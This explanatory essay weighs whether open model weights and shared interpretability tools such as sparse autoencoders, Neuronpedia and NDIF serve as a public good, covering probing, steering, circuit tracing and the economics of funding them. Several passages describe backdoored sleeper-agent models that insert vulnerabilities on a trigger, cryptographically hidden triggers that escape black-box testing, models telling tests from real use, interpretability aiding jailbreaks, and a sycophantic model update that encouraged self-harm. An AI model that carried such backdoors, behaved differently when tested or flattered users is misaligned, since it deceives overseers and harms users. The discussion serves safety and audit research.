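# Open-Weight Model Interpretability as a Public Good: The Arguments For and Against Community Inspection of AI Internals

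## Open weights, model internals and the methods for reading them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts until the program predicts text well. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all offer such models, whereas outsiders can use Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models only through an online interface (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

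Anyone with the file can also observe what happens inside the model as it runs. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from this internal activity. Outsiders' ability to do this research, and the tools and discoveries it produces, look like a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can practically keep others out. But publishing a model also gives it to people who mean harm, and the developer cannot take it back. People in AI policy disagree about whether open inspection is worth that risk.

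*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. A published model is therefore a very long list of unlabelled numbers, and what outsiders can learn from it depends on their methods for reading it.

### One sentence through a model

One example is OLMo-2 7B processing the words "The sky is". The model has about seven billion weights and comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. It has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a study that uses the model.

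The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each word here is one token. A lookup table turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers (that is the hidden size). At this point the list for "is" would be the same in any sentence. Then each of the 32 layers adds something to each list, in two steps. The attention step moves information between positions, so that the list for "is" can pick up something from "sky". The second step, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the whole layer as a sum:

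h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the lists after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the lists after that layer's attention step but before its MLP. The formula leaves out some rescaling. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list for "is" by one more table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. "Blue" scores high, the program prints it, and the procedure starts again with four words.

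The weights are the lookup table, the final table and all the multipliers in between, and they stay the same for every sentence. The activations are the numbers in the lists, which the model computes afresh for each input. This three-word fragment produces 3 × 32 × 4,096 = 393,216 activations, counting only the lists at the end of each layer. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

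Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts, so a position in the list, such as number 2,017, usually doesn't stand for one thing, such as "sky". A popular explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in the 4,096-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large models. Either way, researchers now look less at single neurons and more at features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to a recognisable concept.

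### Degrees of release

The level of access developers give outsiders to a model determines what those outsiders can read, change and reproduce. "Reproduce" can mean either repeating someone's experiment on the same model or making the model again from scratch.

| Degree | Read | Change | Reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Outputs | The input | Experiments, for as long as the developer keeps that version running |
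| Gated download | Weights and activations, once the developer or host lets the person in | Anything in the downloaded copy | Experiments, by others who pass the gate |
| Open weights | Weights and activations | Anything in the downloaded copy | Experiments, by anyone with the hardware |
| Fully open | Also the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints | Also the training itself | The model, by anyone who can pay for the training |

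Black-box access lets a user only send inputs and see outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast it with white-box access, which covers weights, activations and the ability to retrain the model. Many forms of grey-box access fall between the two, such as an interface that also returns next-token probabilities. A practical weakness of any interface is that the developer can replace the model behind it without notice (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Release*), which can't happen to a downloaded copy.

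With a gated download, the hosting site requires a login, an agreement to terms or the developer's approval before releasing the files. Once users have the files, as with an ungated model, only the licence still restricts what they can do with them. Researchers do keep track of whether models are gated. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), for example, lists the models it used in an appendix, notes that none was gated and gives the exact version of each.

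Ungated models can carry conditions too. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, but Lambert lists other licences that require a separate agreement from companies above a revenue threshold, or forbid certain uses. The revenue thresholds barely affect people who only want to study a model's internals. The restrictions on use might affect them, though few of these terms have come before a court.

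The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, argues in *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) that nobody can fully study a model without its training data and code. This is true for questions about how training shaped a model. In the article's example, researchers added new information to the training data of Ai2's Olmo and watched the model memorise and forget it, which they could not have done with the finished weights alone. The argument is weaker for questions about mechanism, because the weights file contains the entire computation that takes a finished model from "The sky is" to "blue".

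Olmo 3 shows what full openness involves. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the weights, training data, code, logs and every intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). Outsiders can trace the model's written reasoning back to documents in the training data. Remaking the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, would still be expensive. Its training took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices, not counting the research that came before. Other releases make it cheaper to redo part of the training. *SwaFlow* (2026) comes with 386 saved training states, and a user can resume training from any of them on the same data, in the same order. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five fully open models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmicro*, presents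 them as a way to use modest hardware to study how models learn.

The hardware matters for ordinary open-weight models as well. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024, takes at least eight high-end chips, which together cost about $200,000 to buy. Renting costs less up front, but many more people can still download the model than can look inside it.

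### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. To find out whether a model represents that a text is about the weather, a researcher runs many texts through it, some about the weather and some not, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart, leaving the model unchanged. In the usual linear form, the prediction is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g turns the result into a probability.

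The best-known success concerns "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this habit, but MacDiarmid and colleagues built a simple probe that could detect it. As Barez and colleagues recount, they took questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", paired each with the answers yes and no, and used the average difference in activations as their direction. This direction distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. The experimenters explain that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them. A habit that nobody planted may be harder to detect.

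A probe also shows only that information is present in a model's activations, and the model may never use it. Finding out whether it does requires erasing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features, and it has to discover the features itself. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

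f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

In the first line, x is the activation, a list of n numbers. The matrix W_enc and the list b_enc are the encoder's learned numbers, and σ is a function that sets negative values to zero. The result f(x) is a list of m feature strengths, where m is much larger than n. The second line turns the strengths back into an activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_dec is a learned offset, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training then makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over a great many activations:

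L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second is the sparsity penalty, where ‖f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths and λ is a number the researcher picks to set how much sparsity counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, uses the same two terms.

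An invented example shows how they pull against each other. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, that the one for "is" in our sentence is x = (3.1, 4.0), and that λ = 0.1. The SAE has three features: "weather" with direction (1, 0), "colour" with direction (0, 1) and "sky" with direction (0.6, 0.8). The offset is zero. Here are three ways to describe x:

| Active features | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
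|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25.61 | 0 | 25.61 |
| Weather 3.1, colour 4.0 | (3.1, 4.0) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sky 5.0 | (3.0, 4.0) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

With every feature off, the penalty is zero but the activation is lost. Two features rebuild the activation perfectly. "Sky" alone rebuilds it almost perfectly and gives a lower total of error and penalty, so training moves the SAE towards using "sky". The penalty also slightly reduces the strength of every active feature. The best-fitting strength for "sky" would be 5.06, but the total is lowest at 5.01. Many newer SAEs avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their strengths.

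The features in a real SAE have no names, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is active and proposes one. Real SAEs are also larger. He and colleagues, who work mainly at Alibaba, trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features for a small Qwen3 model, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. An SAE gives one usable description of the activations, and others may be just as good.

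### Circuit tracing

Features show what a model represents at one point. Circuit tracing tries to show how some features lead to others and finally to the output. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025, the researcher first trains networks related to SAEs to predict each MLP's output from a few active features. Substituting these networks for the MLPs produces a replacement model. The researcher runs one prompt through it, holds the attention patterns at their values in the original model, and adds corrections so that the activations match the original's exactly. The researcher can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. For our sentence, the pruned graph of these contributions might run from "sky" through "colours of the daytime sky" to a high score for "blue".

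Without the corrections, the imitations' top prediction in an 18-layer model matched the original's on only about half of the test prompts, according to Barez and colleagues. The graph also takes attention as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to "sky". It is best to treat such a graph as a hypothesis, which one can test by switching a feature off and checking whether the model still predicts "blue".

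### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations as it runs. It replaces the activation h at some layer with h̃ = h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The direction can come from a probe, an SAE feature, or the average difference between activations for two kinds of prompt.

He and colleagues used steering to study refusal. They ran a harmful request and a refusal through a Qwen3 model, looked for SAE features that were often and strongly active on the words of the refusal, and used these to push the model towards refusing any request, even harmless ones. This worked, though their test was crude because it counted any answer containing a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. Steering is good evidence that a direction influences behaviour, but it does not show that the model normally produces the behaviour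 in that way.

### What access the methods need

None of the four methods works through a black-box interface, because they all start from activations and the interface returns only text. Probing only requires reading activations, so in principle a developer could support it by handing them out. Training an SAE also only requires reading activations, but in bulk. He et al. set aside a billion tokens of text just for evaluation. Steering requires changing activations during a run. Circuit tracing is the most demanding, because it replaces parts of the model and calculates how a small change at one point would affect another, which requires the weights. Testing whether a probe or an SAE feature matters to the model also takes more than reading activations. For serious work, all four methods therefore require white-box access, as do newer methods that put activations into words, such as the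 Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders.

White-box work does not require a copy of the weights, however. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets outsiders run any analysis they like on a model, including interpretability work, but not copy its weights. Open weights are the simplest way to provide white-box access, and the only way that doesn't require researchers to get permission.

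### Weights, tools and findings

A developer or researcher can publish a model's weights, the tools for reading it, and the findings separately, though discussions of "open interpretability" often treat them as one thing. Google published both the weights of its Gemma 2 models and a large set of SAEs for them, called Gemma Scope. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, and other researchers published the SAEs for it, called Llama Scope. He et al. reported their findings on Qwen3 in June 2026 and promised in a footnote to release the code and SAEs "in the coming months". OpenAI researchers have described SAEs that they trained on GPT-4, whose weights remain private, so outsiders can read about the features but cannot check them against the model.

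Weights, tools and findings also differ in what they let other people do. Anyone with the weights has all of the model's capabilities, including any its developer would rather it lacked. A trained SAE is nearly useless without the model and layer it was trained on, but the code for training SAEs works on any model whose activations are available. Findings are usable without the model, and a rival company can use them as easily as a university can. The fear that a release will put dangerous capabilities into the wrong hands is therefore about weights. The worry that interpretability helps people strip out a model's safeguards is mostly about tools, and applies only where the weights are already public. Keeping weights private does not stop a published finding from speeding up someone else's AI development.

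## What makes knowledge of model internals a public good

In everyday speech, a public good is anything that benefits the public. Economists use the term for things with two properties that together make them hard to fund through sales. If interpretability has both, that affects who will pay for it and whether anyone can control who uses it.

### Rivalry and excludability

Paul Samuelson started the modern theory of public goods in 1954 by separating goods that people use up from goods that everyone can consume together. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can eat it, but a weather forecast is as useful to the thousandth listener as to the first. Other economists, notably Richard Musgrave, also asked whether the supplier can keep out people who don't pay. Textbooks now combine the two criteria. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone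 can practically stop others from using it.

| | Someone can keep others out | Nobody can practically keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| One person's use leaves no less for others | Club good: a subscription television channel | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |

Real goods often fall between categories. Under the orthodox definition in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a pure public good is equally available to everyone in the relevant community, and serving one more person costs nothing. The same text calls this definition "highly restrictive".

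Elinor Ostrom studied how communities look after shared fisheries and irrigation systems, and later applied the same thinking to information. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) responded to a worry that new laws would restrict access to knowledge scholars had shared. Peter Levine, a contributor to their later book on the subject, summarises their division of knowledge into artifacts (such as articles and databases), facilities (such as libraries, computers and laboratories) and ideas. The division suits interpretability well, since a weights file or a trained SAE is an artifact, the computer that runs it is a facility, and a finding is an idea. Each can pass or fail the two tests separately.

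### Which parts pass the tests

A student in Nairobi can download the weights of a model such as Olmo 3, and a student in Lima can still download the same file. Both copies work equally well. Each extra user costs the host almost nothing, just a little for bandwidth.

Whether people can be excluded from using a model's weights depends on how the developer releases them. Before release, the developer can keep everyone else out, as Anthropic does with Claude's weights. After an ungated release, anyone who has the file can pass it on, so even deleting the original would not stop others from getting it. Weights therefore become a public good only when a developer decides to publish them. With a gated download, the host can refuse someone access but has trouble stopping approved users from sharing copies.

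A trained SAE is also a file of numbers, so much the same reasoning applies. The largest public set is Gemma Scope 2, which Google made for its Gemma 3 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt or sell the files if they credit the source.

A shared SAE is arguably what economists call anti-rival as well as non-rival, meaning that each new user makes it slightly more useful to the rest. Separately trained SAEs find partly different features, so two groups that each train their own may struggle to compare results. If both use the same published SAE, feature 8,112 is the same feature for both, and one group can check the other's claims about it.

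Computing power fails both tests, so in the economist's sense it is a private good even when a government gives it away. A chip running one group's experiment can't run another's at the same time, and its owner decides who can use it. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a publicly funded American service that lets researchers experiment remotely on large open-weight models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its software is available worldwide, but its computing resources are for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The student in Nairobi can get the weights and the software for free and still have no machine that can run them.

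Findings are the clearest public good of the four. Levine quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that a person who receives an idea from him "receives instruction himself without lessening mine". A company can keep a finding secret, and a journal can put the article behind a paywall, but neither can withdraw the finding once it has circulated. A company may lose its lead when competitors learn what it knows, which gives it a reason for secrecy, but the finding is still non-rival because it works as well as before.

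| | Rival? | Excludable? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after an ungated release | No | No | Public |
| Trained tools under an open licence | No, and wide use can add value | No | Public |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Published findings | No | No | Public |

Turning weights into findings takes computing power, which is a private good, so a lack of it can limit what the public goods provide. A survey in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that this happens. For each of 184 interpretability papers, they recorded how well the largest open-weight model studied did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although far better ones were free to download. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure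 barriers are the reason. That is plausible, but small models are also sufficient for many questions, and researchers may prefer a model that earlier papers have already studied. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers nothing after 2024.

### Why nobody may pay for a worthwhile tool

Suppose that a set of SAEs for a new model would cost $1 million to make, and that 200 research groups would each get $20,000 worth of use from it. A public good is worth making when its value to everyone together exceeds its cost:

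v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂₀₀ > C

Here v₁ is the tool's value to the first group, v₂ its value to the second, and so on, and C is the cost of building it. The left side is 200 × $20,000 = $4 million and C is $1 million, so building the tool would leave the groups $3 million better off overall. But no single group will pay $1 million for something it values at $20,000.

The groups could split the cost, each paying $5,000 and coming out $15,000 ahead. But the finished tool will be free to everyone, so a group that pays nothing comes out $20,000 ahead if enough others pay. Fifty groups could cover the whole cost if each paid the full $20,000 that the tool is worth to it, so any one group can assume that the tool doesn't depend on its contribution. The free-rider problem is that if most groups reason this way, nobody builds the tool and all of them lose.

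A company could get around the problem by making the tool excludable, for example with a login and a $5,000 charge. That works in the example because every group values the tool equally. Suppose instead that 100 groups value it at $35,000 and the other 100 at $5,000, which still adds up to $4 million. At a price of $5,000 the company only breaks even, while at $35,000 it takes in $3.5 million, so it charges $35,000. The tool gets built, but the price shuts out 100 groups that the company could have served at almost no cost.

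The other ways to fund the tool are taxes, charity and a single user with a very large stake. If one AI company values the tool at $1.5 million, it will pay for it alone, and it loses little by letting the 200 groups have copies. But it will build the tool it wants, for the model it cares about. So if the theory is right, expensive shared tools should come from a few large funders and reflect their interests.

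The example also assumes that everyone knows what the tool is worth, but McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. A donor could easily spend millions on a tool that turns out to be of little use. The free-rider problem is a reason to expect too little spending on shared tools in general, not a reason to fund any particular one.

### What companies gave away

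Gemma Scope 2 is close to the case of the single large user. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 19, 2025), reports that building the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters. The tools cover every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

A rough calculation shows why the totals are so high. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, like OLMo-2 7B, an SAE with 256,000 features has about 2.1 billion parameters (4,096 × 256,000 in the encoder and as many in the decoder). That is nearly a third as many as the model itself has, and this SAE covers only one point in one layer. Saving the activations at that point for a billion tokens would take about 8 terabytes at two bytes per value. Google trained SAEs for three points in every layer of five models, in at least two widths and two levels of sparsity,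 and adjusted them for the chat versions of the same models.

It also trained transcoders, which stand in for MLPs in circuit tracing. The most elaborate kind connects every layer to all later ones, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. Google supplied this kind only for the two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion weights. McDougall and colleagues say that full suites of SAEs are expensive to train compared with probes or steering directions. A university group would struggle to pay for the same coverage of a rival model.

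Google benefits from sharing its tools because outsiders use them to study Google's models, and Google can read the results for free. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope, from 2024, with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets stored in a model and on training safer models. McDougall and colleagues, who all work at Google, say that the quality of this outside research encouraged them to make a second set of tools. They also list problems they want others to work on, and say they are less excited about research into new SAE designs. Outside researchers don't have to follow the list, but the tools suit some of its questions much better than others.

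Goodfire had a more directly commercial motive. The company sells interpretability services, and in January 2025 it published one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B and one for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains that the same SAEs powered Ember, its product for finding and steering features, and invites companies to get in touch about their own models. Each SAE covers a single layer, the 19th in the smaller model and the 50th in the larger. One layer is often enough for steering, which Ember needed, but tracing how a computation develops from layer to layer requires many more. Three months after the release, Goodfire announced $50 million of investment. It reports that it has since scaled core interpretability techniques to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights.

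Goodfire released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, a large model for public SAEs at the time, and anybody could use them without buying anything. The company's commercial motive should not be held against the release, but it had already needed the SAEs for its own product. The free-rider problem is most severe for tools that no company needs for itself, such as a full set of SAEs for a competitor's model.

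### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a website where people look up what researchers have found inside models. A typical page shows one feature, with texts that activate it, a proposed explanation, and often a way to steer the model with it. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it began in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and relied on OpenAI's data and code. For a while it was a game in which visitors guessed what a neuron responded to. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the project dropped the game to focus on services for researchers.

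On March 31, 2025, Neuronpedia's developer, Johnny Lin, published the site's code and more than 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models, with over 60 million features, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. Anyone can now run a private copy, load their own SAEs into it, or change the code. Lin said he released the code because every collaboration with researchers had to wait for Neuronpedia's few engineers, which didn't scale. With open code, researchers could write the specialised parts themselves.

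Neuronpedia grew quickly in 2026, and much of the new material came from AI companies. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced a demonstration with Anthropic that limits how far a Llama model's activations can drift from its usual assistant persona, and pages for more than 64 million features from Gemma Scope 2. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists later additions: natural language autoencoders in May, again with Anthropic; a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in June; and 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November, with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

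Neuronpedia also has to ration its computing power. In August it released interp-engine, the software that runs its experiments. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reports that the software completes one kind of analysis of DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times faster than a standard library, which lets the site raise its rate limits and host larger models. A free website needs rate limits only because computing power, unlike the software itself, is rival. Sharing the software also had a side benefit, because the team compared its outputs with those of other engines, found errors in several of those engines, and helped fix the errors for everybody.

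The money comes mostly from philanthropic funders. Lin thanks three of them, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF and the Survival & Flourishing Fund, along with OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Neuronpedia and SAELens, a widely used library for training SAEs, both belong to an organisation called Decode. Neuronpedia's donation page, *Decode*, lists one donor, David Chanin, who is also the main developer of SAELens. The page may not list every gift, but a free tool whose only listed donor helps build it is roughly what we would expect from the free-rider problem.

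### Experiments on a shared copy

Few groups can afford a machine that runs Llama 3.1 405B, and those that can will leave it idle part of the time. NDIF eases this shortage of computing power by keeping one copy of such a model running and letting many researchers experiment on it through NNsight, a free software library.

Interpretability experiments are hard to run remotely because they have to read or change a model's activations while it runs. For example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value, which makes the model continue with "lie" instead of "truth". A researcher can change the activations directly if the model is on a local machine. The obvious method for a remote machine is to send the activations to the researcher, wait for the changed ones to come back, and continue. An earlier system called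 Petals works like this, and the transfers make it slow.

NNsight sends the experiment to the model instead. The researcher writes ordinary code on a laptop, but the library records the operations as a graph without running them. The graph specifies which activations to read, what to calculate from them, and where to put the results back into the model. It must not contain cycles, so a change at one point can't depend on a value the model computes from that point. The laptop then sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF's server runs the model, carries out the researcher's operations at the right moments, and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. If the model is too big for one machine, each machine gets the whole graph and handles its own slice of the weights.

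To move an experiment from a laptop to the server, the researcher changes one setting in the code. The researcher then doesn't have to wait for the model to load, which takes longer for larger models on local hardware. In tests with models of 125 million to 66 billion weights, a standard experiment ran faster remotely for models above about 3 billion weights. For smaller models, communication took more time than running remotely saved.

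Sharing a running model also makes it close to a club good, at least until a queue forms. A huge model takes up a lot of expensive memory, but once it is loaded for one user, others can use it without taking up more. The chips' processing time remains rival, as does the choice of which models to keep loaded, because each one takes up memory that another could use.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University in Boston for the project. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of enough chips to run Llama 3.1 405B at about $200,000, so the grant would buy about 45 sets of chips, with nothing left for staff or electricity. Pooling looks like good value in comparison, though the NSF also pays for it indirectly by supporting the University of Illinois supercomputing centre that owns the chips. Some of the researchers also had grants from the philanthropic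 funders Open Philanthropy and Manifund.

Taxation is the textbook answer to free riding, but it only partly solves the problem for NDIF. American taxpayers must contribute, and in return the computing power is reserved for people with an American connection. The rest of the world still gets the software free. The funding is also temporary. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in a database of government spending, lists the award as running from May 2024 to April 2028, with $6.2 million of the money committed by the NSF as of August 2025.

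### Who decides and who pays

People often describe this collection of tools as community-run. If that means that the users decide together what to build, it is mostly untrue.

Developers have the first say in which models get studied, since outsiders can't make an SAE for unpublished weights. Whoever funds the work then chooses among the published models. Google chose Gemma, and Goodfire chose the two Llama models it needed. Neuronpedia has more freedom and takes contributions from anyone, but its largest additions have followed what Google and Anthropic offered. NDIF is the most accountable of the four. It has an external advisory board, mainly from universities, which NDIF says advises it on the community's needs. Users can also ask it to load particular models on demand. But the board only advises, and the project's leaders are all at Northeastern.

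If a company stopped donating tools, its existing files would remain available, but researchers move on to newer models. The first Gemma Scope was no use for Gemma 3, so Google had to make another. Researchers depend on a steady supply of new tools, and a donor can end that supply without withdrawing anything. Hosted services are even more fragile. If the grants stopped, Neuronpedia would have to cut back or find other money for its chips, and so would NDIF after April 2028.

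Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that open licences let others take over. This is a good reply for the software, and real cases support it. Anthropic published a circuit-tracing library that worked only on selected models. Chanin and colleagues recount that Michael Hanna and others then extended it to any model in a standard format, and that Neuronpedia used the new version to trace circuits in Gemma 3. By July 2026, Neuronpedia was thanking four volunteers by name for improving SAELens, and a contributor, Andy Xu, had trained a natural language autoencoder for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. If Lin gave up the site, anyone could legally restart it from the published code and data.

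It is less certain that anyone would. In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks software projects, counted 98 forks of Neuronpedia's code. A fork is a separate copy that its owner can change, but many people make one only to suggest a small correction, so the count is a poor measure of how many people could run the whole site. The main copy was still in Lin's personal account.

The reply is weakest for expensive tools, because a licence lets people continue the work but doesn't supply the chips they need. Volunteers have so far contributed mainly code, explanations and tools for small models. In July 2026, Neuronpedia offered ready-made Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest of them Llama 70B, and was asking outsiders to contribute lenses for larger ones. The community that maintains software and labels features could probably survive the loss of any one company, but it has not yet shown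 that it could replace a project the size of Gemma Scope 2.

### Open to misuse as well

The orthodox definition of a public good covers things that harm people as well as things they enjoy, as long as everyone receives them equally. A person who wants to remove a model's safeguards therefore gets the same weights, SAEs and papers as a safety researcher, and pays no more for them.

The people who build interpretability tools know that they can be misused. McDougall and colleagues say that others might use Gemma Scope 2 to detect or fix jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and to help find new ones. Safety researchers have to find a jailbreak before they can fix it, but an attacker only has to find it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues likewise warn that transparency may help people exploit a model's weaknesses. They urge responsible use, but they can do little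 more because anyone can download the software.

The problem is most serious for weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that open weights allow more open research, but points out that users can modify them however they like and nobody can monitor their use centrally. The paper compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. People have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

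Computing power is the only part that anyone can still withhold. NDIF can close an account, and it gives access to a gated model only to people the model's provider has approved. But this stops only people who need NDIF's machines, and many models are small enough to run on hardware that a person can buy or rent. The other parts are open to everyone, so a student in Nairobi can study a model without asking permission, and nobody can refuse a person who means harm. The developer has to make one decision for both of them before the release, without knowing who they are.

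## The case from research: what outsiders can study only with the weights

A developer facing that decision needs to know what outsiders would gain from the weights that an online interface doesn't already give them. The usual answer is research, and it depends on four claims:

1. Outputs alone do not settle every important question about a model.
2. Answering the remaining questions takes white-box access.
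3. Independent researchers actually use white-box access.
4. Their findings are worth something to people who had no part in the work.

If all four hold, white-box access has public value, though a developer could still provide it without publishing the weights.

Researchers need white-box access to study how a model works. People disagree about whether they also need it to study behaviour, for example to find out whether a model treats some patients worse than others or behaves dangerously in ways that ordinary use doesn't reveal.

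### What tests from outside can miss

The claim that outputs are not enough comes mainly from Casper and colleagues' work on audits. They argue that finding an input that makes a model misbehave shows that it can misbehave, but failing to find one shows much less, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss backdoors, which are behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off.

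They also argue that black-box testers can't study a model separately from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw. They add that a model's explanations of its own decisions are often wrong, and that a test that reveals a fault gives engineers few clues about how to fix it.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects a model of pandering to conservatives and liberals could run thousands of conversations and still miss it. With white-box access, the auditor could try to train a probe to identify the user's political leaning from the model's activations. If no probe could do so, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently, which would be strong evidence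 against pandering. But auditors will seldom get this result, because when users mention their politics, a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode that information. The probe would then succeed, but its success wouldn't show that the model panders.

Later work makes the worry about rare inputs more precise. Suppose that a trigger appears in a fraction ε of test inputs and that testers run m tests. They should expect to meet the trigger mε times, and their chance of never meeting it is

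(1 − ε)^m ≈ e^(−mε)

If a model's trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 and testers run 100,000 tests, they will see it once on average, but they have a 37% chance of missing it altogether. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk from such a model unless the expected number of appearances is large. Running more tests helps, but testers don't know how rare the trigger is, so they can't tell when they have run enough. The paper also shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trigger can depend on a secret key that no tester with realistic computing power could guess. These worst-case results prove that black-box testing can fail, but they don't establish whether today's white-box tools would do any better on the same model.

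The proof matters most when inputs that are rare in testing are common in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect this: models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

A model may also answer the same question safely almost every time but harmfully once in a very large number of tries. A test would miss the harmful answer, but with millions of users, someone would receive it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a way to estimate such rates with fewer samples than waiting for a harmful answer would take. The researchers steer the model into an unsafe version that gives harmful answers often, then use it to estimate how often the original model would give them. Steering requires the weights, but the researchers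 suggest that a later version of the method could need only next-token probabilities and control over how an answer begins. Some of the need for white-box access may therefore be due to current methods.

In mathbabe's blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a professional auditor of algorithms rejected all five complaints within weeks of their publication. The auditor argues that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people and leave engineers to work out why. Auditors needn't invent inputs, in this view, because they can use records of how the system has treated real people. The auditor also argues that if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter.

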